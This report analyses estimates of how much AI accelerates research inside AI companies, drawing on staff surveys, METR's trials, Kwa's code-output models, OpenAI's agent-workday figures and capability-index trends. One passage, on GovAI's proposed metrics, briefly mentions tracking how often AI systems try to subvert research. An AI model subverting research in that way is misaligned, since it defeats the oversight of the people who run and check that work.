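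But both figures are averages over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably been growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests the company now finds AI far more useful for research than at the start of the year.

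## What do staff surveys show, and can they be trusted?

A company that wants to estimate its labor acceleration can start by asking its staff. For several of its models, Anthropic has asked employees how much more productive the model makes them and whether it could replace an entry-level researcher.

| Model | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | How much does it raise productivity? | By 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100% |
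| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months? | 11 put the chance below 50% at first, and 15 after Anthropic followed up |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 | How much more do people produce than with no AI? | About 4 times as much |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | 1 said it already could, and 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months |

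A gain of 100% means producing twice as much, so the productivity answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3 times to 8 times, with a median of 2 and a mean of about 2.5. A reader of Redwood Research's April post quoted these figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The group is so small that leaving out a single answer of 700% would lower the mean gain from 152% to about 115%.

Anthropic reports the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview in two places. The model's system card gives a geometric mean of around four, compared with no AI, and adds that the answers varied widely. *When AI builds itself* gives a median of around four from Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff. These are almost certainly the same survey, since METR describes the one in the system card as a Slack poll of 130 people. The median also shows that a handful of enormous answers can't have produced the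 figure, because about half the respondents must have answered four or more.

The reader who quoted the Opus 4.6 results calculated that Mythos Preview was 59% better for productivity by dividing 4, a geometric mean, by 2.52, an arithmetic mean. The two aren't directly comparable, because large answers raise an arithmetic mean much more. The median answer doubled from 2 to 4. Neither comparison is very reliable, because different people answered each time and the earlier group had only 16 of them.

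### Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55

Anthropic wrote in the system card that it took the fourfold figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model. Greenblatt objected that the figure had no clear meaning. Outsiders couldn't tell which kind of productivity the staff had in mind, how long they had spent on their answers, or whether Anthropic's leaders believed the result. Most people couldn't judge for themselves, because Anthropic hadn't released the model to the public. Yet the poll was almost the only direct public evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company.

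Greenblatt also described how his forecasts would change if the figure really meant a serial labor acceleration of 4. His median forecast for AI that automates coding would move from 4 years away to 1.3, and his forecast for AI that matches people at AI research would move from 5 years away to 2.5. He would shorten them mostly because models were already more capable than he had thought, and much less because he expected faster progress afterwards.

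His own estimate was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model of November 2025, he guessed 1.3. He had low confidence in these numbers and kept the second decimal place only because rounding would lose some information. One reader suspected that he would disbelieve a reported fourfold gain whatever the evidence. He replied that he had sources other than surveys, such as talking to Anthropic employees and using the model. Redwood Research's post also includes his impression that reasonably informed employees who had thought about the question in some detail believed the figure was closer to 1.5 than to 4.

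This is in effect another staff survey, an informal one with no published sample or question, so 1.55 is not a measurement. A public statement gives the figure some support. In a February 2026 podcast, quoted by another reader, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said coding models gave "a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. If he meant the overall pace of AI progress, Greenblatt's conversion gives a labor acceleration of about 1.45 to 1.6. If he meant staff productivity, the labor acceleration was only 1.15 to 1.2. On either reading, his estimate was lower than the median of 2 that his employees gave for Opus 4.6 at about the same time.

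Anthropic has since published more about the poll in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. It expects the true gain was less than fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their biases or about subtleties in the question. If respondents didn't pay attention to the definition, readers won't be able to work out what the answers measured even if Anthropic publishes the exact wording.

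Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the survey's wording anyway, along with how long people spent answering, and to say so if it didn't find the survey very meaningful. He also asked for estimates in clearly defined terms, with reasons, from the company as a whole and from individual leaders such as co-founder Jared Kaplan. He thought a third party should ideally run the surveys or interviews, which could also make the results comparable between companies.

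His most debatable proposal is to survey employees who understand the different measures of productivity and are interested in AI forecasting, rather than an unbiased sample. These people are less likely to confuse the value of their work with the time they save. But they may share a view about how fast AI will progress, and some of them may have formed it by talking to each other. METR recommends asking managers, or researchers who study the company's productivity, because they are closer to decisions about whether AI tools are worth the money. A company could survey all of these groups and publish the results separately, so that readers could see how much the answer depends on who is asked.

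### Replacing an entry-level researcher

Anthropic gave much more weight to the question about replacing staff. With most of its tests saturated, it relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees to argue in February that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes that survey in detail. Anthropic shared the questions with METR under a nondisclosure agreement and could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions.

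The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" L4 within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model act on its own. An L4 is an entry-level researcher or engineer at Anthropic. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought it was impossible and someone who put the chance at 45% had to give this same answer, so even if everyone chose it, the risk could still have been large. METR suggests adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

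The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the top of the survey that it was a main input to the decision about ASL-4, a tier in the company's safety policy. The table with the crucial question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee who thought the model was nearly good enough had to contradict the company's stated expectation. METR considers each of these issues minor, along with the small number of respondents, but calls the missing low option significant.

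Five of the 16 employees didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some of the other eleven may have misread the question too, but Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

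Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so the correct result was 15 answers of "less than 50%" and one missing answer. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, then removed that criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

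METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but mostly because of other evidence. METR had evaluated the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

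The public's experience with Opus 4.6 took months to accumulate, and a company has no comparable evidence when deciding about a model it has just built. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so less of this evidence was available.

For that model, Anthropic asked 18 people whether it could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer and published their answers without following up. It suspected that clarifying conversations would lower the numbers, as they had before, but left readers to adjust for that themselves, which was an improvement. The respondents also listed the model's main weaknesses compared with an L4, including managing its own work on vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organization's priorities, research taste, and checking its results. This list is probably more useful than a count of 18 answers, because people can check for the same weaknesses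 in the next model. In a later system card, Anthropic still judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research.

Answers about replacement can't be used to check answers about productivity, because the two measure different things and are likely to err in opposite directions. The replacement answers in the Opus 4.6 survey probably understate the model's ability because of how Anthropic worded the question and followed up on it. Productivity answers probably overstate the benefit, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

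### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known evidence of this overestimation comes from a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) recounts.

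The slowdown is now only of historical interest because AI tools have improved so much since then. The gap between what people believed and what was measured still matters, because METR knows of no other study that has compared the two for the same people on the same metric.

One reader of Redwood Research's April post proposed adjusting Anthropic's survey by this gap, and got a labor acceleration of perhaps up to 1.5. The result depends on how people misjudge time. A fourfold gain means that work takes 25% as long as before. If people always underestimate the time by 39 percentage points, as in the trial, the true figure is 64%, a gain of about 1.6 times, which is very close to Greenblatt's estimate. But people may instead underestimate by a constant ratio. Developers in the trial believed their tasks took 80% of the normal time when they took 119%, so they underestimated by a factor of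 about 1.5. At that ratio, the 25% becomes 37%, and the gain is about 2.7 times. The trial provides no evidence for one correction over the other, and different people using much better tools may not make the same error at all.

METR (2026) tried to get a more recent measurement with a second trial, which began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and covered more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For new developers, they took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

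This affected the results by changing who took part and which tasks they submitted and finished. Some developers refused to take part, and they were probably the ones who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another never finished any of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

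Suppose a developer has two groups of tasks, which would take 28 hours and 12 hours by hand. AI would cut the time for the first group by 4% and the second by 90%, so all the work would take about 28 hours instead of 40, making the developer about 1.4 times as fast. If the developer submits only the first group, the trial will show a 4% saving.

Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they often worked on something else while waiting. METR concluded that its data gave only very weak evidence about how much the speed-up had grown since early 2025. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or randomizing people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for every task or for none. Randomizing people would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but it would probably make recruitment even harder. As AI improves, it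 becomes harder to find people who will work without it, and the comparison tasks they complete become slower and more expensive.

Even a perfect trial of this kind wouldn't measure serial labor acceleration, because it would compare only the time people take on the tasks they submit.

### Can people estimate the value of their work?

METR's early 2026 survey of technical workers asked about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2 as of March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 a year later. For March 2025, respondents gave a factor of 1.3, although a METR trial had measured a slowdown at around that date. The trial involved different people and measured time instead of value, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but hindsight evidently hadn't made people much more cautious in their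 estimates.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and so answered more realistically, but they may also have overcorrected, or their work may have suited AI less well. A lack of time savings probably doesn't explain the difference, since even the smallest time saving in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) was about 1.5-fold.

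The highest answers in the survey look the least reliable. METR looked at seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that didn't fit METR's impression of what AI agents can do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspected that the quantity had grown more than the value. It couldn't judge the remaining two. If Anthropic's poll included similar answers, they would have raised its geometric mean somewhat, but they can't explain a median of four.

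People may also struggle with the arithmetic. METR asked how long it would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI, and separately what fraction of the value would have remained without it. Someone who answered "twice as long" to the first question should have answered "roughly half" to the second, but the two sets of answers were noticeably inconsistent. The sample also wasn't representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR suspects that they had thought more about AI or held unusual views on it.

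METR tried to test people's sincerity by asking what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary. That seems consistent with a substantial gain, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit of employees' extra productivity. METR would rather ask employers what they would give up, and take the tools away from some people for a month.

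### A better question

None of these surveys asked about serial labor acceleration as Greenblatt defines it. The following question does, and it is meant to avoid the problems that he and METR identified. It is for managers and others who can see the work of more than one team.

> Suppose your company could spend the next year in one of two ways. It could keep its current AI tools, or it could have no AI tools newer than 2020 but have everyone work X times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading, thinking and coding, without getting tired or doing worse work. In the second case, the company would have the same staff and the same computing power for experiments, and experiments would take as long to run as they do today. It would have had six months to prepare and could choose different projects from its current ones. Judging only by progress toward better AI models, and ignoring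 any difference in safety, which would you choose at each of these values of X: 1.1, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 10? At what value of X would you have no preference? What low and high values are you 80% sure that answer lies between?

The question uses separate choices because most people would find it easier to accept or refuse a particular offer than to think of a number. A list of values can still influence the answers, so some respondents should get a different list. The six-month period matches the adjustment period in Greenblatt's 2024 definition but is somewhat arbitrary.

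The company should also ask how many times longer last week's actual work would have taken without AI. The answer ought to be higher than X. If most respondents give the same number for both questions, they are probably reporting a general impression of how helpful AI is, and the company shouldn't call the result serial labor acceleration.

If a company discusses the answers with respondents, it should include everyone or choose people at random, and publish the figures from before and after the discussions. It should also report how long each person had used the model. METR wants to survey the same people repeatedly, partly to compare their predictions with their later reports. At an AI company, repeated surveys would also show whether people lower their estimates for a model once they are used to it. Anthropic noticed something similar with Mythos Preview, when several early claims that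 the model had independently made a major research contribution turned out to be exaggerated.

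## Can labor acceleration be inferred from code output and agent use?

Surveys depend on what people believe about their own work. AI companies also keep records of what their staff and their AI agents do, and they have begun to publish summaries. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Anthropic, its engineers on average merged 8 times as much code per day as they did before the company had coding agents. (Merging code means adding it to the shared codebase.)

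Anthropic gives the earlier period as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. The two baselines differ little because code per person stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb only in 2025. It reached 2.5 times its 2021 to 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times that level in the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, but the volume of code has grown almost everywhere. The code-hosting platform GitHub received about a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was on pace for about 14 billion in a year. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that programmers had become fourteen times as productive.

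### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for researcher uplift, his term for the serial labor acceleration of researchers. His July 2026 note for METR starts with the same assumptions as the earlier example of one researcher's week, that the new code is as concise and as good as the old and that AI helps only with coding. The simplest version of his model also uses the same Cobb-Douglas formula:

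research output = code^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code output grows by a factor M and the other work stays the same, researcher uplift is U = M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83, as in that example.

Kwa is unsure about β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding, and the uplift estimate depends heavily on it. The uplift is 3.5 if β was 60%, 2.3 if it was 40%, and 2 if it was one third. His conclusion that the uplift exceeds 2 therefore holds only if researchers spent more than a third of their time coding. That seems likely for research engineers, but less so for scientists who mostly plan experiments and interpret results.

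### Why substitutability barely matters

Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily code can replace other work, while the CES formula lets this vary through the elasticity of substitution, σ. This elasticity is 1 for Cobb-Douglas, lower if code and other work are complements, and higher if they are substitutes.

Suppose researchers always divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Two equations then hold:

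U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The new quantity, g, is how many times as much code a researcher produces per hour of coding. Anthropic hasn't published g, but it has published M. Once someone picks a value for σ, the two equations determine both g and U. Kwa did this for a range of values, keeping β at 0.5:

| σ | Code per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
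|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

At σ = 0.5, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers soon have as much code as they can use and cut their coding time from half the week to about a sixth. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the hours, they must code about 23 times as fast. They gain mainly from having more time for other work. At σ = 2, extra code is so useful that they spend most of the week coding, so they need to code only 4.8 times as fast to produce eight times as much.

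The uplift is nearly the same in both cases. Researchers would have written far more than eight times as much code if AI had made coding 23 times as fast and they also had a use for unlimited code. The increase would have been far less than eight times if coding had become only slightly faster and extra code was not very useful.

It is partly luck that the answers agree so closely. For values of σ near 1, Kwa shows that the change in U is roughly

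Δ ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. Anthropic's value of 8 happens to be close to that, so raising σ by 1 changes the uplift by only about 2%. The uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2.

The uplift estimate will depend more on σ if code output keeps growing. With twenty times as much code, the same range of σ would give an uplift between 3.4 and 6.0. Even then, code output would be a better starting point than coding speed, because it also reflects how much code researchers find worth having. A company that knew only that its researchers coded eight times as fast per hour would get an uplift between 2.2 and 4.5.

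### What eight times the code implies about researchers' time

The eightfold figure also rules out some values of σ. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and researchers used to spend half the week on each, instantaneous coding would let them do at most twice as much other work. They would then need only twice as much code, so the eightfold increase would not occur.

Slightly higher values of σ are possible but strange. At σ = 0.3, researchers would code 114 times as fast as before and spend less than an hour and a half of a forty-hour week on it. Kwa finds it reasonable to believe that they code less than 23 times as fast and spend more than 17% of their time coding, which implies that σ is at least 0.5. This is evidence that Amdahl's law underestimates the acceleration.

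However, the argument assumes that researchers write only as much code as is worth their time. Someone who already believes that code is a poor substitute for thinking could conclude from the same figures that people at Anthropic write too much of it. Anthropic's codebase also includes products such as Claude Code, and product code can be worth writing because it brings in customers, even if it does little for research.

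### Easy code and important code

AI probably speeds up some code more than other code. Researchers can let an agent write a throwaway plotting script, but they have to be careful with the code for a large training run. Kwa's third model divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes code, which replace each other poorly (σ = 0.5). He assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, so if one goes 27 times as fast, the other goes 3 times as fast. The answer then depends on how much coding time went to low-stakes code before AI:

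| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speed-up on low-stakes code | Speed-up on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4× | 2.1× | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8× | 2.4× | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6× | 2.8× | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9× | 3.6× | 2.66 |

In the 50% row, researchers now spend only about a quarter of their coding time on low-stakes code, yet they produce about 12 times as much of it as before and about 4 times as much high-stakes code. Total output is eight times the old amount, but its value is only about six times as high because most of the growth is in less important code. The square root of six is roughly the 2.49 in the table.

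Except in that row, Kwa's weights for the two kinds of code don't match his assumption about how researchers divided their time before AI. With weights that do match, the uplift is about 2.4 at a low-stakes share of 30% and about 2.8 at 90%. His conclusion still holds, since both figures are above 2. Kwa mentions that Claude checked the math but no other person did.

An estimate of labor acceleration based on code output would be too high if AI helped only with low-stakes code. Suppose researchers spent a quarter of their coding time on such code, AI made it 29 times as fast, and they didn't change how they divided their time. They would write eight times as much code (0.25 × 29 + 0.75 = 8), but under Cobb-Douglas assumptions throughout, the uplift would be only about 1.5. Kwa thinks this case is unlikely because people now write very little code of any kind by hand, and because many developers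 refused to work without AI in METR's second trial.

### What could bring the figure below two

If the true increase in code is fourfold instead of the eightfold Anthropic counted, coding alone gives an uplift of exactly 2, since √4 = 2. Coding alone therefore gives an uplift above 2 unless Anthropic's count overstates the useful code by a factor of two or more.

One possible reason is that AI writes more lines of code to do the same thing. Ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial could use AI on some tasks but not on others. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines on the tasks where they could use it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), though Kwa calls this estimate sketchy. If the same ratio holds at Anthropic, code output has grown 4.4-fold, and his model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

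Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. He believes AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and that newer models aren't much wordier. If so, wordiness explains little of the growth from 2.5 to 8 times the old level. But AI may have been writing only about half the code then, so the code as a whole could have become wordier as AI's share rose to more than 80%. People who no longer have time to read all their code may also let it bloat.

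The code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR generate a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check, which nobody would have done by hand. The CES model allows for some of this low-value code by treating each extra line as less valuable than the last, but the value might fall faster than the model assumes.

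Such code probably has some value. If people choose to spend an hour on a task that AI makes less than 25 times as fast, they presumably expect that hour to be worth as much as an hour of ordinary coding. The task would have taken less than 25 hours by hand, so the code must then be worth at least 4% of what they would normally produce in that time, which is a very low floor.

The floor also depends on people choosing well, and they may not, because directing agents can be more fun than planning experiments. Kwa expects this distortion to grow as AI gets better, whereas wordiness is closer to a constant factor.

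He is less worried about Anthropic's definition of a contributor as anyone who has written code in the past twelve months. Salespeople who start coding with Claude would normally lower the average. The average would rise if people who rarely contribute stopped, but he thinks this is unlikely.

Nate Rush, who commented on a draft for METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa inferred too much from one figure, because no single metric can fully show what is happening. He suggests AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, that gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's April estimate of 1.55 for the whole company.

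Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone. By Greenblatt's conversion, a speedup of that size would fall well short of doubling the pace of AI progress. Kwa gives two reasons why the total could be higher. AI may also help with other work, and if it makes that work even 1.3 times as fast, 2.83 becomes 3.22. Code output was also rising during the quarter, and a simple extrapolation puts it above ten times the old level by the end of June.

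Kwa writes that the uplift would be below 2 only if wordiness, useless code or poor use of time had very large effects and AI helped little with other work. The first condition seems too strong. Under his central estimate, wordiness alone reduces the uplift from coding to about 2.1, and that figure falls below 2 if another tenth of the code is worthless. Whether the total is above 2 probably depends on how much AI helps with other work, which code counts don't measure.

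### How many hours OpenAI's agents work

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that its research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

The number has kept growing, and as of a November update, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). If researchers work five days a week, that is about 8 agent-workdays per human workday.

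OpenAI's September figure measures how long agents ran, not how much they got done. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output for every day that people worked. The figure amounts to about 25 hours of running time per human workday, which a researcher could reach by keeping a single agent busy around the clock. An agent that spends the night on a dead end adds to the total. A new model that did the same work in half the time would halve the total, even though the staff would be better off.

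If an agent-workday were worth exactly as much as a human one, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of 4.1 times its staff in August, a parallel labor acceleration of 4.1. With the exponents of 0.4 to 0.7 that forecasters use for extra people, this would be a serial labor acceleration of 1.8 to 2.7. But an hour of an agent's time can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so the actual acceleration could be well outside this range.

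OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The intern claim is about what AI can do, whereas labor acceleration depends on how much the company gains from it. An intern who can do a three-day task may save three days or almost none, depending on how often someone has to step in and how often the work is wrong. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months before the September post. Agents succeeded on their own in 35% of all tasks of that length in October, up from 13% in March, according to the company's November update, *Research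 acceleration: The jagged frontier*. These figures don't contradict the claim, since interns work under supervision, but that supervision takes time.

Success also varies widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of training-run monitoring tasks without help, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warns that these rates also reflect which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

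Some of OpenAI's other figures measure research more directly. In August, the number of experiments per person running them was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. However, OpenAI had also acquired much more compute, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. Serial labor acceleration compares two companies with the same compute, so the part of the increase that came from extra compute shouldn't count.

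Other benefits don't appear in code counts. As agents took over troubleshooting, researchers posted fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions. The people who used to answer those questions now have time for other work.

### What OpenAI's staff would give up

The November update includes a survey that resembles Greenblatt's thought experiment more closely than any of the activity data does. OpenAI asked research staff how much of their team's headcount they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. In a separate question about their team's compute, the median answer was 30%.

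If a team at 60% of its size with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, adding agents is equivalent to multiplying the staff by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. With exponents of 0.4 to 0.7, this is a serial labor acceleration of only 1.2 to 1.4. The answer about compute gives a similar figure, since under Greenblatt's Cobb-Douglas formula a labor acceleration of about 1.34 would offset a 30% loss of compute.

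These figures are far lower than one reported at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average. The companies and models differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap this large. People may give much lower estimates when they have to name something they would lose.

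OpenAI's question could also understate the benefit. The hypothetical removed only frontier coding agents, so respondents may have imagined keeping older AI tools, while Greenblatt's definition removes nearly all AI. Team leaders may also be reluctant to give up colleagues, even hypothetically. The figures of 1.2 to 1.4 depend on exponents that nobody has measured well, and they are better evidence that the choice of question matters than that OpenAI's labor acceleration is so low.

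In another poll, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. This is nearly the comparison in OpenAI's 2025 threshold for "High" AI self-improvement. By the rough conversion given earlier, help from such an engineer is worth a labor acceleration of about 1.3 to 1.6. The poll was small, but the answers were almost unanimous, so the true figure for these researchers is unlikely to be below that range.

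### Which data would narrow the estimate

Companies could publish better data for this purpose. Chan and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the research organization GovAI, propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Five of them mainly concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to subvert research and which actions they may take without approval. Two others track AI's scores on research tasks and how much less compute a given level of performance needs each year. The remaining seven bear more directly on labor acceleration:

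| Metric | What it could add to the estimate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | How far people have moved toward or away from coding | Privacy, and time spent thinking away from a screen |
| Trials comparing people with and without AI | How much faster AI makes a given task | Expensive, and results depend on the tasks chosen |
| Staff surveys | Gains on work other than coding | People misjudge their own productivity |
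| Defects in AI-generated work | How much of the extra output is sound | Companies may define defects differently |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether growth in output comes from more or better staff | Performance is hard to compare |
| How compute is divided between activities | How much compute agents take from experiments | Commercially sensitive |
| Compute's share of research spending | How strongly progress depends on labor | The share also rises when training runs get larger |

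Time records would be the most useful addition to Kwa's estimate, but they wouldn't improve it much on their own. They would show how much time researchers spend coding now, which would help determine σ, but σ hardly affects the estimate. The estimate depends far more on β, the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and records started today can't measure that.

A company could calculate β from the growth in its code output (M), the speed-up per hour of coding (g), and the share of time its researchers now spend coding. Code output has grown by the speed-up per hour times the change in hours, so β = g × (present share of time spent coding) / M. Suppose M = 8, a trial found that researchers code 8 times as fast, and time records showed that they now code for 40% of the week. They must then have coded for 40% of the week before as well, so β would be 0.4 and the Cobb-Douglas estimate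 would fall from 2.83 to 2.3. The trial would have to include the same mix of code that people write at work, or the calculation would combine a speed-up on one kind of code with the output of another.

A broader trial could measure much of the gain directly by comparing the same researchers with and without AI on all their work. METR considers such an experiment hard to organize but extremely informative, The Decoder reports. But researchers working without AI would still have colleagues who had it, so the result wouldn't fully describe a company without AI.

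None of the 14 metrics shows how wordy or how useful the code is. A company could measure wordiness with little effort by having a model remove every line it can from samples of human-written and AI-written code without changing what the code does, then comparing how much of each is left. To estimate how much code was barely worth writing, the company could check how much of it anyone still runs after six months, excluding scripts meant to be used only once.

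Commercial secrecy limits what outsiders will see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies give sensitive figures only to auditors or governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. But they rate the sensitivity of time-use data as low to moderate and that of staff surveys as low. A wordiness ratio would probably reveal even less, so Anthropic could publish some of the numbers missing from Kwa's estimate without revealing much.

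## Can AI's contribution be read from the pace of model improvement?

Surveys and activity records cover the work that goes into AI research, but a company can also look at the results. If AI is speeding up research a lot, new models should improve faster than they used to. Anthropic introduced a measure of this kind in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity, and it describes the pace of progress, which Anthropic's threshold refers to. But a faster pace is hard to tell apart from noise, and even a clear change wouldn't show that AI had caused it.

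### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. Anthropic's own version of the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

The method, item response theory, is also used to score school exams. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, and puts both on the same scale. In the usual formula, a model with capability C should score

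1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, but a model that has taken only a few gets a less certain score.

Anthropic sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points. Mythos Preview scored about 159, so the company's best score rose by roughly 1.3 points a month over 22 months.

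To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' scores against time, leaving out any model that didn't improve on the best one before it. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. A ratio of 2 means capability has risen twice as fast since the breakpoint as before it.

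### The bend at Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, at the three models before Mythos Preview, and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Capability had clearly risen faster than before, but the estimate of how much faster varied widely with the breakpoint.

An imaginary example shows how one good model can produce such a wide range. Suppose the index normally rises one point a month. Model B comes out four months after model A and scores four points higher, which is on trend. Model C comes out two months after B and scores eight points higher than B. Measured from B, the index has risen four points a month, a slope ratio of 4. Measured from A, it has risen 12 points in six months, a slope ratio of 2.

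With so few models after the breakpoint, the slope ratio also can't distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. If model D comes out two months later and gains only the usual two points, the ratio measured from B falls from 4 to 2.5. Anthropic acknowledged it didn't know whether the new trend would continue.

Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview. A model far enough above a benchmark's difficulty that *a*(C − D) is 4 should score 98.2%, and raising *a*(C − D) to 5 adds only about one percentage point. Easy benchmarks are therefore a poor measure of how much better a very capable model is, and Mythos Preview's capability score had a wide margin of error.

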